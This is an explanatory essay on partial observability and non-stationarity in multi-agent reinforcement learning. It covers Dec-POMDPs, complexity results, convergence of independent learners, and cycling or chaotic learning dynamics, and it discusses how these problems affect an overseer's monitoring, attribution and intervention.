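# Partial observability and non-stationarity in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and what they mean for oversight

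## What does it mean for agents to learn together with partial views?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents might drive warehouse robots, time a district's traffic lights or route packets through a network. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Two complications distinguish the field from the study of a single learning agent. First, an agent usually receives only some of the information relevant to its decision, a condition called partial observability. Second, the other agents are learning at the same time, so the results of an agent's actions can change even though the environment's rules have not. This is called agent-induced non-stationarity.

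Partial observability and non-stationarity also affect the overseer, the person, organisation or program that monitors the agents, traces outcomes to them and intervenes. Most of the exact results concern small games and simulations in which agents learn as they act, whereas most teams of language-model agents now in use keep their weights fixed while they work. One family of mathematical models covers both kinds of system, but a finding about one may not apply to the other.

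### One agent, with a full view and then a partial one

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes single-agent reinforcement learning as a loop. The agent observes the state of the environment, meaning everything about it that affects what happens next, and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state and produces a reward, a number that measures how good the result was for the task. The agent then updates its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It aims for a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. Because the return includes future rewards, a good policy may accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

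The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything from the past that helps predict the next state, so the agent gains nothing from remembering how it got there.

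Q-learning, a classic method for such problems, keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The bracket is the difference between the updated estimate and the old one. For a single agent that observes the full state, the estimates converge on the true values, as Amato (2024) notes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, provided the agent explores enough and the learning rate shrinks suitably. Other methods adjust the policy directly, and neural networks replace the table when there are too many states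 to list. The guarantee for Q-learning also requires T and R to stay the same over time, and they don't when an agent treats other learning agents as part of its environment.

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent receives an observation that depends on the state but may be noisy or incomplete. In a well-known test problem, there is a tiger behind one of two doors and treasure behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the treasure door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. Listening has a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85 per cent of the time. If the agent hears one sound from the left and opens the right-hand door, its average reward for opening the door is −6.5. After two sounds from the left, the chance that the tiger is there rises to about 97 per cent, and the average reward for opening the right-hand door is about 6.7. After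 one sound from each side, the odds are even again.

A policy based only on the latest sound could not distinguish these cases, so the agent has to act on its history, the sequence of its observations and actions so far. Amato warns that policies based on a single observation, although they do well in some simple problems, can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

Histories grow with every step, but a lone agent can replace its history with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) describes this summary as lossless, meaning that an agent that acts on its belief can do as well as one that acts on the whole history. In the tiger problem, a single number is enough, the probability that the tiger is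 on the left. To update its belief, an agent must know how states change and how observations arise. Learning agents often lack this knowledge, so in practice many systems feed the history to a neural network with a memory.

### Several agents

A team that shares one reward while each member acts on its own observations calls for a larger model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato defines it by nine elements, ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩ (with Ω here for the sets of observations):

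- I is the set of agents.
- S is the set of global states, together with a probability distribution over the state in which the process starts.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes up a joint action.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action.
- R gives the reward for a state and a joint action. There is one R for the whole team.
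- Ωᵢ is the set of local observations that agent i can receive.
- O gives the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the state it led to.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps before the process ends.
- γ is the discount factor, which can equal 1 when the horizon is finite.

At each step, all the agents choose their actions at the same time, each using only its own history. The state then changes, the team receives a reward, and each agent receives its own observation. A solution is a joint policy, with one policy for each agent.

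The restriction on what a policy may use is mainly what separates this problem from a single-agent one. If the agents could pool all their observations at every step, instantly and without penalty, the nine elements of the definition would stay the same, but one controller could choose the joint action from the joint history. The team would then amount to a single agent with a very large set of actions. Designers often allow such pooling during training but not at deployment, an arrangement called centralised training with decentralised execution.

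If the agents have different rewards, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game. (In a plain stochastic game, every agent observes the state.) States and observations work as they do in a Dec-POMDP, but the notion of a best joint policy no longer applies, because what is best for one agent may be bad for another. Game theorists instead look for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

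### Why a belief about the state is not enough

Members of a team can't each simply keep a belief about the state and act on it, as a lone agent does. The tiger problem with two agents shows why. The agents face the same doors, but each hears its own sounds, and neither observes what the other hears or does. If both open the treasure door, they earn 20, and if both open the tiger's door, they lose 50. If they open different doors, they lose 100, wherever the tiger is. If one agent opens a door while its partner listens, the payoff is the same as in the single-agent problem, minus 1 for the partner's listening.

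Suppose both agents have listened twice and one of them has heard the tiger on the left both times. It now believes with 97 per cent probability that the tiger is on the left, but the value of opening the right-hand door also depends on what its partner does. If the partner is about to open the same door, the team's expected reward is about 17.9. If the partner is going to keep listening, it is about 5.7. If the partner has heard the tiger on the right twice and is about to open the left-hand door, the team will lose 100 for certain. To choose well, the agent therefore has to consider what its partner may have heard and the policy by which its partner responds, as well as where the tiger is likely to be.

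So an agent needs probabilities over more than states to predict the result of its action. In *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (2023), the planning agent assigns a probability to each combination of a state, the other agents' histories and the other agents' policies, which lets it treat its own problem as an ordinary POMDP. But it then has a much bigger space to reason about, and it must start with a set of policies that the other agents might be following. A team's designer doesn't have even that starting point, because those policies are among the things the designer has to find.

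### How hard the problem is

The number of possible policies grows rapidly with the number of steps, even in the tiger problem, which has only two states and two agents. Over two steps, a policy specifies one of three actions at the start and one after each of the two possible sounds, which makes 27 policies per agent and 729 joint policies. Over four steps, a policy has to cover 15 possible sequences of sounds, which makes about 14 million policies per agent and about 2 × 10¹⁴ joint policies. Over six steps, there are more than 10⁶⁰ joint policies.

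Some methods are faster than exhaustive search, but they can help only so much. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a reissue of work from the early 2000s, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved that solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, even with only two agents. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in exponential time, meaning time that multiplies whenever the problem grows by a fixed amount. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class. It follows, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. Finding the best joint policy most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. By contrast, solving an MDP takes polynomial time, and exact methods for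 a finite-horizon POMDP take exponential time in the worst case.

Bernstein and colleagues prove this by turning a puzzle known to be NEXP-complete into a game for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether a huge grid can be filled with given types of square tile, under rules about which may sit next to which. In the game, the environment picks two positions on the grid at random and reveals one to each agent, and each agent names a tile. The team loses a point if the positions are the same but the tiles differ, if neighbouring positions receive tiles that may not touch, or if the corner gets the wrong tile. Each agent's policy therefore amounts to a complete tiling of the grid, and the agents avoid every loss only if both hold the same valid tiling. A single controller that saw both positions would find the game easy, because it would only need to name two tiles that fit each other. The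 game is hard for two agents because neither knows which position the other was shown.

Bernstein and colleagues also showed that, with three or more agents, the problem stays NEXP-complete even if the agents' combined observations always identify the state, as long as each agent must act on its own observations alone.

This result describes the worst case for exact planning, in which the designer knows all nine elements and computes the policies in advance. Many particular problems are far easier. The difficulty is also not unique to decentralised teams, since, as Amato remarks, most real-world problems are intractable to solve optimally. But the result does mean that nobody should expect a general method for finding the best joint policy, and the policies that training produces are in most cases approximations whose distance from the best is unknown.

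### The matching game and two ways to learn

Much of what happens between learning agents also appears in a game with no hidden state. In each round of the matching game, two agents choose 0 or 1 without seeing each other's choice. Both receive 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. If one agent chooses 1 with probability p and the other with probability q, they match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Two agents that choose at random match half the time, while two that always choose 0, or always choose 1, match every time. Both solutions earn the same reward, so the agents need a convention, a pattern that works because each agent has learned to expect it.

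In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) used this game, with a reward of 10 for a match, to compare two kinds of agent. An independent learner keeps a value for each of its own actions and treats its partner as part of the environment. Suppose instead that a match pays 1 and a mismatch pays 0. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the agent's value for choosing 1 is 0.5, a match on 1 raises that value to 0.55 and a mismatch lowers it to 0.45. A joint action learner observes what its partner did and keeps a value for each of the four combinations of choices. It also counts how often its partner has made each choice, and uses those frequencies to work out the average value of each of its own actions before deciding.

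In their experiment, averaged over 100 trials, the joint action learner did only somewhat better than the independent learner, even though it has more information. Suppose the partner has chosen 1 in seven rounds out of ten. The joint action learner combines this frequency with the reward of 1 for a match, so it values choosing 1 at 0.7. An independent learner facing the same partner for long enough also arrives at roughly 0.7, because that is the average reward it has received for choosing 1. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) repeats this explanation for the small difference, and adds that independent learners are often competitive when deep networks replace the tables. In the matching game, an agent could also work out its partner's choice from its own choice and the reward, but the independent learner doesn't do this. With more than two actions, a reward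 of 0 would no longer reveal what the partner did.

How the agents explored also affected whether they coordinated. If both keep choosing at random, each agent's two actions yield the same average reward and no convention forms. When Claus and Boutilier let the agents favour whichever action currently looked better and explore less over time, the independent learners coordinated quickly. They settled on each of the two conventions in about half the trials.

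Language-model agents face the same choice between equally good conventions, but usually without repeated rounds in which to learn one. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) models such agents as members of a Dec-POMDP. The agents' weights do not change, so any adaptation comes from the text in their context. In one of the paper's games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light to tell her partner Bob which it is. A correct guess by Bob earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can also give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which is the sensible choice for players who have never agreed on a code. In one recorded failure, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, used "light on" to mean cat, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as Bob, took it to mean dog. Gemini's written reasoning had included the point that neither code was better than the other.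 Both models have newer successors, but the paper's results for several later models are mixed, and more capable models did not reliably coordinate better.

A team whose agents communicate can still be modeled as a Dec-POMDP. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) does this for a team of language models that exchange messages. Each agent keeps its own context, the messages it receives become part of its local information, and sending a message counts as an action.

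### The overseer's three tasks

People who write about overseeing AI agents divide the work in different ways, but three tasks recur. One is monitoring, which means gathering enough information about what the agents are doing to understand it and notice when it needs attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) emphasizes understanding, saying that the people responsible must be able to see enough of the agents' activity to interpret it and intervene.

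Attribution means finding which agents or actions caused an outcome, and how much each contributed. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the word in a legal and practical sense, to mean tying an action to a particular agent, its user or some other actor. They list this as a separate function from detecting and remedying harm. An overseer may need both kinds of attribution, since knowing who operates an agent does not establish that the agent caused the failure. In a team, the chain of causes can also pass through several agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that what an agent does can depend on something it saw or concluded much earlier, or on what another agent told it.

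Intervention means changing what the agents do. An overseer might override a single action, stop an agent, undo its work or alter its policy. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, describes meaningful oversight as the ability to monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between conditions for successful intervention that depend on the overseer and those that depend on the situation. The overseer needs authority, skill, a willingness to act and a correct understanding of what is happening, which comes from monitoring. The situation must allow an intervention that addresses the risk.

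The overseer, like the agents, usually has only a partial view. A person can follow only so much of what many agents do, and sometimes the record itself is incomplete. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes an agent that probes a company's server. The company has a log of the requests but no direct way to connect them to whoever runs the agent. Even in the matching game, overseers could see different amounts. One might receive only the team's rewards and so know how often the agents match. Another might also see the individual choices. A third might hold saved copies of both policies and could work out what each agent would have done in rounds that never took place.

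## Why does the world seem to change when only the agents do?

An agent that treats its partners as part of the environment does not track their behavior separately. When it learns that an action works, that result depends on both the environment's rules and how its partners were behaving at the time. Even if the rules stay the same throughout training, the results of the agent's actions can change as its partners learn.

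### The rule that one agent experiences

Take a stochastic game, in which every agent sees the global state s. The true transition function T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) gives the probability of the next state s′ when agent i takes action aᵢ and the other agents take actions a₋ᵢ. Agent i doesn't control a₋ᵢ, and an independent learner doesn't see it either. The others choose those actions with probability π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s), the product of their individual policies. What agent i experiences is the true rule averaged over their choices:

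Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The sum runs over every combination of the others' actions, and the same averaging gives agent i's expected reward. T is constant, but the sum also depends on π₋ᵢ, so Tᵢ changes when the others' policies change, unless the change in their actions makes no difference to the outcome. For example, a heavy door might open only if two robots push it together. If one robot's partner pushes nine times out of ten, the robot's own push opens the door with probability 0.9. If the partner later pushes only twice out of ten, the same push opens the same door with probability 0.2.

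*Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) includes this average in the equation for an agent's Q-values and identifies π₋ᵢ as the part that changes over time. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy and the game stay the same.

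The matching game has no states to move between, so only the reward matters. A match between agents A and B gives a reward of 1 and a mismatch gives 0, so A's expected reward for choosing 0 is the probability that B chooses 0. When that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, A's expected reward for choosing 0 falls with it, and its expected reward for choosing 1 rises from 0.1 to 0.8. A's best choice therefore switches from 0 to 1, although the rewards for a match and a mismatch haven't changed.

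A may be slow to find this out. Suppose it has learned the old values, 0.9 for choosing 0 and 0.1 for choosing 1, and always takes the choice with the higher estimate. It keeps choosing 0, and its estimate for 0 falls towards 0.2, which is still higher than its outdated estimate for 1. A can't learn that 1 now gives an average reward of 0.8 until it tries 1 again, either to explore or because an unlucky run has pushed its estimate for 0 below 0.1.

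The non-stationarity goes away if the other agents stop learning. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) points out that single-agent methods are enough when the others follow a fixed policy, even a random one. This matters for teams of language models with fixed weights, because each agent's policy, understood as a function of everything in its context, stays the same until somebody replaces the model or its instructions. A partner that sees only part of that context may still see the agent's behaviour change, but the cause is partial observability rather than learning.

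Learning partners also undermine the Markov assumption. B's current policy depends on earlier rounds, so those rounds help predict what B will do now. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* gives formal conditions under which this happens. They depend partly on whether an agent can observe the effects of the others' actions.

*LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound on how much a change in some agents' policies can shift the other agents' returns. The bound increases with the size of the policy change, the size of the rewards and the discount factor γ, which sets the weight on future rewards. Because the bound has (1 − γ)² in the denominator, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it a hundred times larger. The actual shift may be far smaller than the bound.

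### When the same observation comes to mean something else

So far every agent has seen the state. Under partial observability, agent i must infer both the state and the others' histories h₋ᵢ from its own history hᵢ. The rule it experiences becomes

Tᵢ(s′ | hᵢ, aᵢ) = Σ p(s, h₋ᵢ | hᵢ) · π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | h₋ᵢ) · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where the sum now also runs over the possible states and the others' possible histories. The others' policies enter this formula twice. They determine what the others will do next, as before, but they also affect the first term, the inference from hᵢ, because the others' past actions helped to produce what agent i has observed. As Foerster and colleagues note, these indirect effects make the equation much harder to handle than the fully observable one, and they know of no tractable way to compute them.

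A game with a speaker and a listener isolates the effect on inference. The speaker sees a light that is red or blue with equal probability and sends the message 0 or 1. The listener sees only the message and names a colour, and both agents earn 1 if the colour is right. At first the speaker sends 1 with probability 0.9 when the light is red and 0.1 when it is blue. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the light is red, given the message 1, is

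(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The listener learns to answer "red" to 1 and "blue" to 0, and it is right 90 per cent of the time. Then the speaker changes its policy and sends 1 with probability 0.2 when the light is red and 0.8 when it is blue. When the listener receives a 1, the probability that the light is red is now 0.2. If the listener keeps its old answers, it is right only 20 per cent of the time, whereas swapping them would make it right 80 per cent of the time.

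The speaker has already acted by the time the listener answers, so the listener doesn't need to predict any further action. Its only difficulty is that the same observation now indicates a different state. The speaker sends the message 1 in half of all rounds under both policies, so an overseer who only counted messages would not notice the change. To detect it, the overseer would need either the rewards or a record that pairs each message with the colour of the light.

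A message like this has meaning only by convention between the two agents. In a case study from *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), agents that had adapted to each other learned brittle conventions, which failed when their partners did not adapt. The same models learned policies grounded in their observations when the task required it, so the paper attributes the problem to the benchmark's design rather than to a basic limit of the models.

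An agent's history can help because it contains evidence about the other agents as well as the state. Lin and colleagues observe that an agent may therefore need history even when it can see the full state. But they also warn of "policy drift", in which all the agents' policies change while the evidence accumulates, so older parts of the history reflect how the other agents used to behave.

### Other reasons why results change

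Rewards vary even when no agent is learning. If B always chooses 0 with probability 0.7, A's choice of 0 sometimes earns a reward of 1 and sometimes nothing, but its average reward stays at 0.7. The environment may also be random. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) discusses a game in which one pair of actions gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. An agent has to learn that this pair gives 7 on average, without mistaking the variation for a change in its partner's behavior.

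Exploration adds another kind of noise. An exploring agent departs from the action it currently rates best in order to learn about the alternatives. If each of n agents explores independently with probability ε, the probability that at least one is exploring at a given moment is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1, this is 19 per cent for two agents and 65 per cent for ten. Exploration at a constant rate is just part of the randomness in a fixed policy. But if a partner mistakes an exploratory action for a lasting change and adapts to it, that adaptation is a lasting change, and other agents may adapt to it in turn. Matignon and colleagues call this cycle the alter-exploration problem. Designers also usually reduce exploration during training, which changes how the agents behave even if their value estimates stay the same.

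An environment shift is a change in the rules. Maisonhaute and colleagues distinguish it from the changes that learning partners cause, but a single agent may be unable to tell them apart. Suppose the operator of the matching game reverses the rule, so that a mismatch earns 1 and a match earns nothing. If B still chooses 0 with probability 0.9, A's expected reward is now 0.1 for choosing 0 and 0.9 for choosing 1. A's expected rewards would be the same if the rule had not changed and B had begun to choose 0 with probability 0.1. However much data A collected on its own choices and rewards, it could not tell which of the two had happened.

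Somebody who can also see B's choices could easily tell whether B or the rules had changed. An overseer with saved copies of both policies could rerun them under the same conditions, and if the average reward still differed, the rules must have changed. Spotting a change promptly in a live system and judging whether it is harmful is a harder statistical problem.

### The assumption that fails in Q-learning's proof

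Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved the convergence guarantee for Q-learning in *Q-Learning*. Besides enough exploration, the proof requires a table of estimates, bounded rewards, and learning rates that, for each state and action, sum to infinity while their squares sum to a finite number. Learning partners violate a further assumption, that the average reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's own action.

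The proof makes it fairly easy to see where the problem occurs. Watkins and Dayan imagine writing each step of the agent's experience on a card, with the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate. The cards form a pile in order of time, with the agent's initial estimates on the bottom card. To take an action, a player searches down from the top for a card with the current state and chosen action, then tosses a coin whose chance of heads is the card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the card's reward and moves to its next state, using only the cards further down. On tails, the player discards the card and keeps searching.

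Watkins and Dayan show that the agent's Q-values after n steps equal the best achievable values in the card game with n cards, and that the card game's average rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real environment as the pile grows. The Q-values must therefore approach the true values. But the argument requires every card for a given state and action to be an unbiased sample of the same process. When partners are learning, early and late cards are samples of different processes, so there may be no single environment for the card game to approach.

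Suppose A uses a learning rate of 1/n the nth time it tries a choice in the matching game. This satisfies the conditions on the sums and makes each estimate a plain average of all the rewards so far for that choice. A tries each choice 100 times while B chooses 0 with probability 0.9, and another 100 times after that probability drops to 0.2. On average, A's estimates will then be 0.55 for choosing 0 and 0.45 for choosing 1. Neither estimate is correct for B's old policy or its new one, and they favor 0 although 1 is now the better choice. A needs about 134 tries of each choice under B's new policy before its estimates, on average, rank 1 above 0.

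With a constant learning rate of 0.1 and the old values as a starting point, about nine tries of each choice are enough. But a constant rate violates the condition that the squared learning rates have a finite sum, so the estimates keep moving with every reward, even if B's policy settles. Shrinking learning rates suit a fixed environment because they give old evidence lasting weight, which is a drawback when the partners are learning too.

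Learning can still succeed without the guarantee, as it did in Claus and Boutilier's experiment, where independent learners coordinated quickly. If all the policies settle, the rule each agent experiences also becomes fixed, but the proof gives no reason to expect the policies to settle.

### Stale experience

Deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, adds another source of delay. The agent stores its experience in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, often using each record several times. This steadies training and makes better use of the data. But a record of the speaker-listener game such as "message 1, answer red, reward 1" was typical under the speaker's old policy and is rare under the new one. Training on it strengthens a response that no longer works. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that replay is riskier with several learners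 than with one, because old records come from old combinations of policies.

Foerster and colleagues tested replay on battles in the video game StarCraft, in which teams of three or five soldiers fought equal numbers of computer-controlled soldiers. Each agent controlled one soldier, saw only the part of the map around it, and learned independently. Ordinary replay of stored experience in effect trained each agent to respond to all of its teammates' past policies at once, which wasted much of the data. Agents with replay still did better than agents without it in every setting. Without replay, the networks overfitted to the narrow range of situations that arose once exploration had declined.

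Some agents could also partly work out how old a record was. In these battles, the soldiers moved more or less at random early in training, and a network with a memory could detect this from the sequence of observations. Foerster and colleagues could predict the exploration rate reasonably well from the network's internal state, even though the rate was not one of its inputs. In other versions, they gave the network the exploration rate and the training iteration to correct for stale data.

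### Cooperation under a shared policy

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used similar inputs to find out why a large population of learning agents stops cooperating. They placed 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid with opposite edges joined. At each step, every agent chose to cooperate or defect and played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators received 1 each, and two defectors received 0 each. A defector facing a cooperator received 1 + D, and the cooperator received −D. Each agent's reward was its own average over the four games rather than a shared team reward.

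All 900 agents used and trained one Q-network. Its input was five bits, which encoded the last actions of the agent and each of its neighbours. Exploration was controlled by a temperature setting. An agent chooses almost at random when the temperature is high and mostly takes the action with the higher estimated value when it is low. The temperature fell linearly over 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee then switched learning off and measured the share of cooperative actions over another 5,000 steps at a fixed temperature of 0.10. They averaged the results over 30 runs with different random seeds.

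Cooperation declined steadily as either exploration during training or D increased. The largest D between 0.10 and 0.40 at which cooperation stayed above 55 per cent fell as exploration rose. The decline also appeared in grids of up to 2,500 agents and with different network sizes, optimisers and discount factors. Training remained stable, but the network settled on a solution with little cooperation.

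As exploration increased, the network seems more likely to have lost the ability to distinguish cooperating from defecting than to have learned that defecting pays more in any single round. Weng and Lee argue against the second explanation by noting that cooperation fell with exploration even when D stayed the same, but that alone doesn't rule it out. Their measurements of the network's values are more informative. With D at 0.25, defecting would be worth exactly 0.25 more than cooperating if neighbours never reacted to it. The gap between the two estimated values instead shrank towards zero as exploration increased, although the prospect of retaliation could also have narrowed it.

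Weng and Lee attribute the failure partly to the shared network and partly to the five-bit input. Four cooperating neighbours might reflect stable cooperation early in training and a short-lived coincidence later, when most agents defect, but the input is the same in both cases. Stale replay probably contributed little. The memory held 90,000 records and the agents added 900 at every step, so it covered only about the last 100 steps.

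To test the role of the shared network, Weng and Lee randomly divided the agents into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. The limit on D then stopped falling at high exploration and partly recovered, but cooperation was so much lower with separate networks that they had to define the limit at 15 per cent cooperation instead of 55. Smaller groups made cooperation less sensitive to exploration but didn't restore it to a high level.

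Adding information to the input had mixed effects:

| Added to the five bits | Effect on cooperation as exploration increased |
|---|---|
| Temperature only | Modest gains at low and middling exploration, then a fall to below the original network's level |
| Training progress only | Large gains in a narrow middle range, then a sharp fall |
| Both | Stable, with a slight rise |

The combined result is good evidence that the input matters, since Weng and Lee changed nothing else, but weaker evidence that missing information was the whole cause. Within one run, the temperature falls linearly with time, so an agent that knows the temperature can work out how far training has progressed. Something other than the extra information may explain why the two signals worked so much better together. The agents also still trained a single network, where their conflicting experience can interfere. Weng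 and Lee call the added signals a diagnostic, not a solution, and maintain that collapse persists at high exploration despite such measures. That claim is hard to reconcile with the slight rise they report when the network receives both signals.

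## Does joint learning settle down?

The convergence proof for Q-learning no longer applies when an agent's partners are also learning, but the agents' policies may still settle. Whether they do depends on the game, the learning rule and the size of each update. Almost all the evidence comes from proofs and simulations for small games whose players never stop learning.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

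If joint learning comes to rest anywhere, the natural place is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. With Vᵢ for agent i's expected return, the condition is

Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′. In an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε. The matching game has three Nash equilibria. Both agents can always choose 0, both can always choose 1, or both can choose at random with equal probability. In the random one they match only half the time, yet neither can do better alone, so agents can settle and still perform badly.

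A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions in which no agent would earn more on average by always taking one fixed action while the others kept to the distribution. In the matching game, one example is a coin toss that decides whether both agents choose 0 or both choose 1. They match every time, and an agent that always chose 0 instead would match only half the time. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the agents choose independently.

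### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the matching game with opposed interests. Agent A receives 1 if the choices match and −1 if they differ, and agent B receives the reverse. In the only Nash equilibrium, each agent chooses 0 with probability 1/2, because the opponent could exploit any bias.

Suppose A chooses 0 with probability ½ + x and B with probability ½ + y. A's expected payoff is then 4xy and B's is −4xy. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, study players who learn by gradient ascent. Each player moves its probability in the direction that raises its own payoff, by a step size η times the slope of that payoff. Here the slopes are 4y for A and −4x for B, so the simultaneous updates are

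x ← x + 4ηy
y ← y − 4ηx

When one squares the new values and adds them, the cross terms cancel. The new x² + y² equals the old one times 1 + 16η², so every update takes the players further from equilibrium. With η = 0.05 the factor is 1.04:

| Step | A's probability of 0 | B's probability of 0 | x² + y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.0400 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.460 | 0.0416 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.420 | 0.0433 |
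| 3 | 0.676 | 0.382 | 0.0450 |
| 4 | 0.652 | 0.346 | 0.0468 |

B chooses 0 less often because A favours it. That makes 0 a worse choice for A, which then also chooses it less often, and their choices move in a cycle. One cycle takes about 32 steps, after which A chooses 0 about 87 per cent of the time, up from 70. At step 48, A reaches the limit and chooses 1 every time.

Smaller steps slow the outward drift, and Singh and colleagues show that with infinitely small steps the path closes into a loop. If B waits for A's update and responds to the new x, then x² + y² + 4ηxy stays constant as long as neither player reaches a limit, and the players circle without drifting outwards. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) analyses this arrangement. The players don't reach the equilibrium in either case.

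### Chaotic learning

Joint learning can also follow chaotic paths, which are harder to predict than circling. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) simulated two players learning rock-paper-scissors by replicator dynamics, a continuous-time idealisation of reinforcement learning in which an action becomes more frequent when its reward is above the player's average. When a tie gave neither player a reward, all simulated paths were regular. When a tie gave one player a bonus at the other's expense, the game remained zero-sum but some paths became chaotic. With a bonus of 0.5, the paths from four of the five starting points they tabulated were chaotic. For the most chaotic of these, the gap between two paths that start almost together doubles about every 11 units of time. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that nobody could tell in advance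 which kind an arbitrary starting point would produce.

These results assume continuous time, but ordinary step-by-step updates can also be unpredictable. In *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019), a small square of starting points for matching pennies stretches into a long, thin strip over 1,800 updates.

Adjusting the learning rate along the way does not necessarily help. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023), in *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*, model a very large population of drivers who choose between two routes. Each route's cost rises in proportion to its traffic. If x is the share on the first route and b its equilibrium share, the next share is

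x / [x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b))]

where a is a learning rate that grows with the size of the population. Suppose b is 0.6 and a is fixed at 10. From a start of 50 per cent, the share on the first route goes to 73, 42, 81 and then 34 per cent. Everyone responds to the same costs at once, so the population overshoots.

In the adaptive version, the drivers raise the learning rate a when the two routes have been about equally good on average and lower it when one has been clearly better. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues prove that chaos remains if the equilibrium split is not exactly even and the lowest permitted rate exceeds a threshold that depends on b. There are then uncountably many starting points for which the paths from any two come arbitrarily close and move apart again, infinitely often. The theorem does not cover learning rates that shrink to zero, because the rate has a positive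 minimum.

### Why no rule works in every game

Each of these examples uses a particular learning rule, so a better rule might still always reach equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that no rule in a broad class does. They call a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustment can depend on its own payoff function and everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Gradient ascent is uncoupled. Their theorem covers smooth, deterministic, continuous-time rules that respond only to current strategies, and it requires that small deviations from equilibrium die away exponentially. They give games with a single Nash equilibrium for which no such uncoupled rule converges both in the game itself and in all games with nearly the same payoffs.

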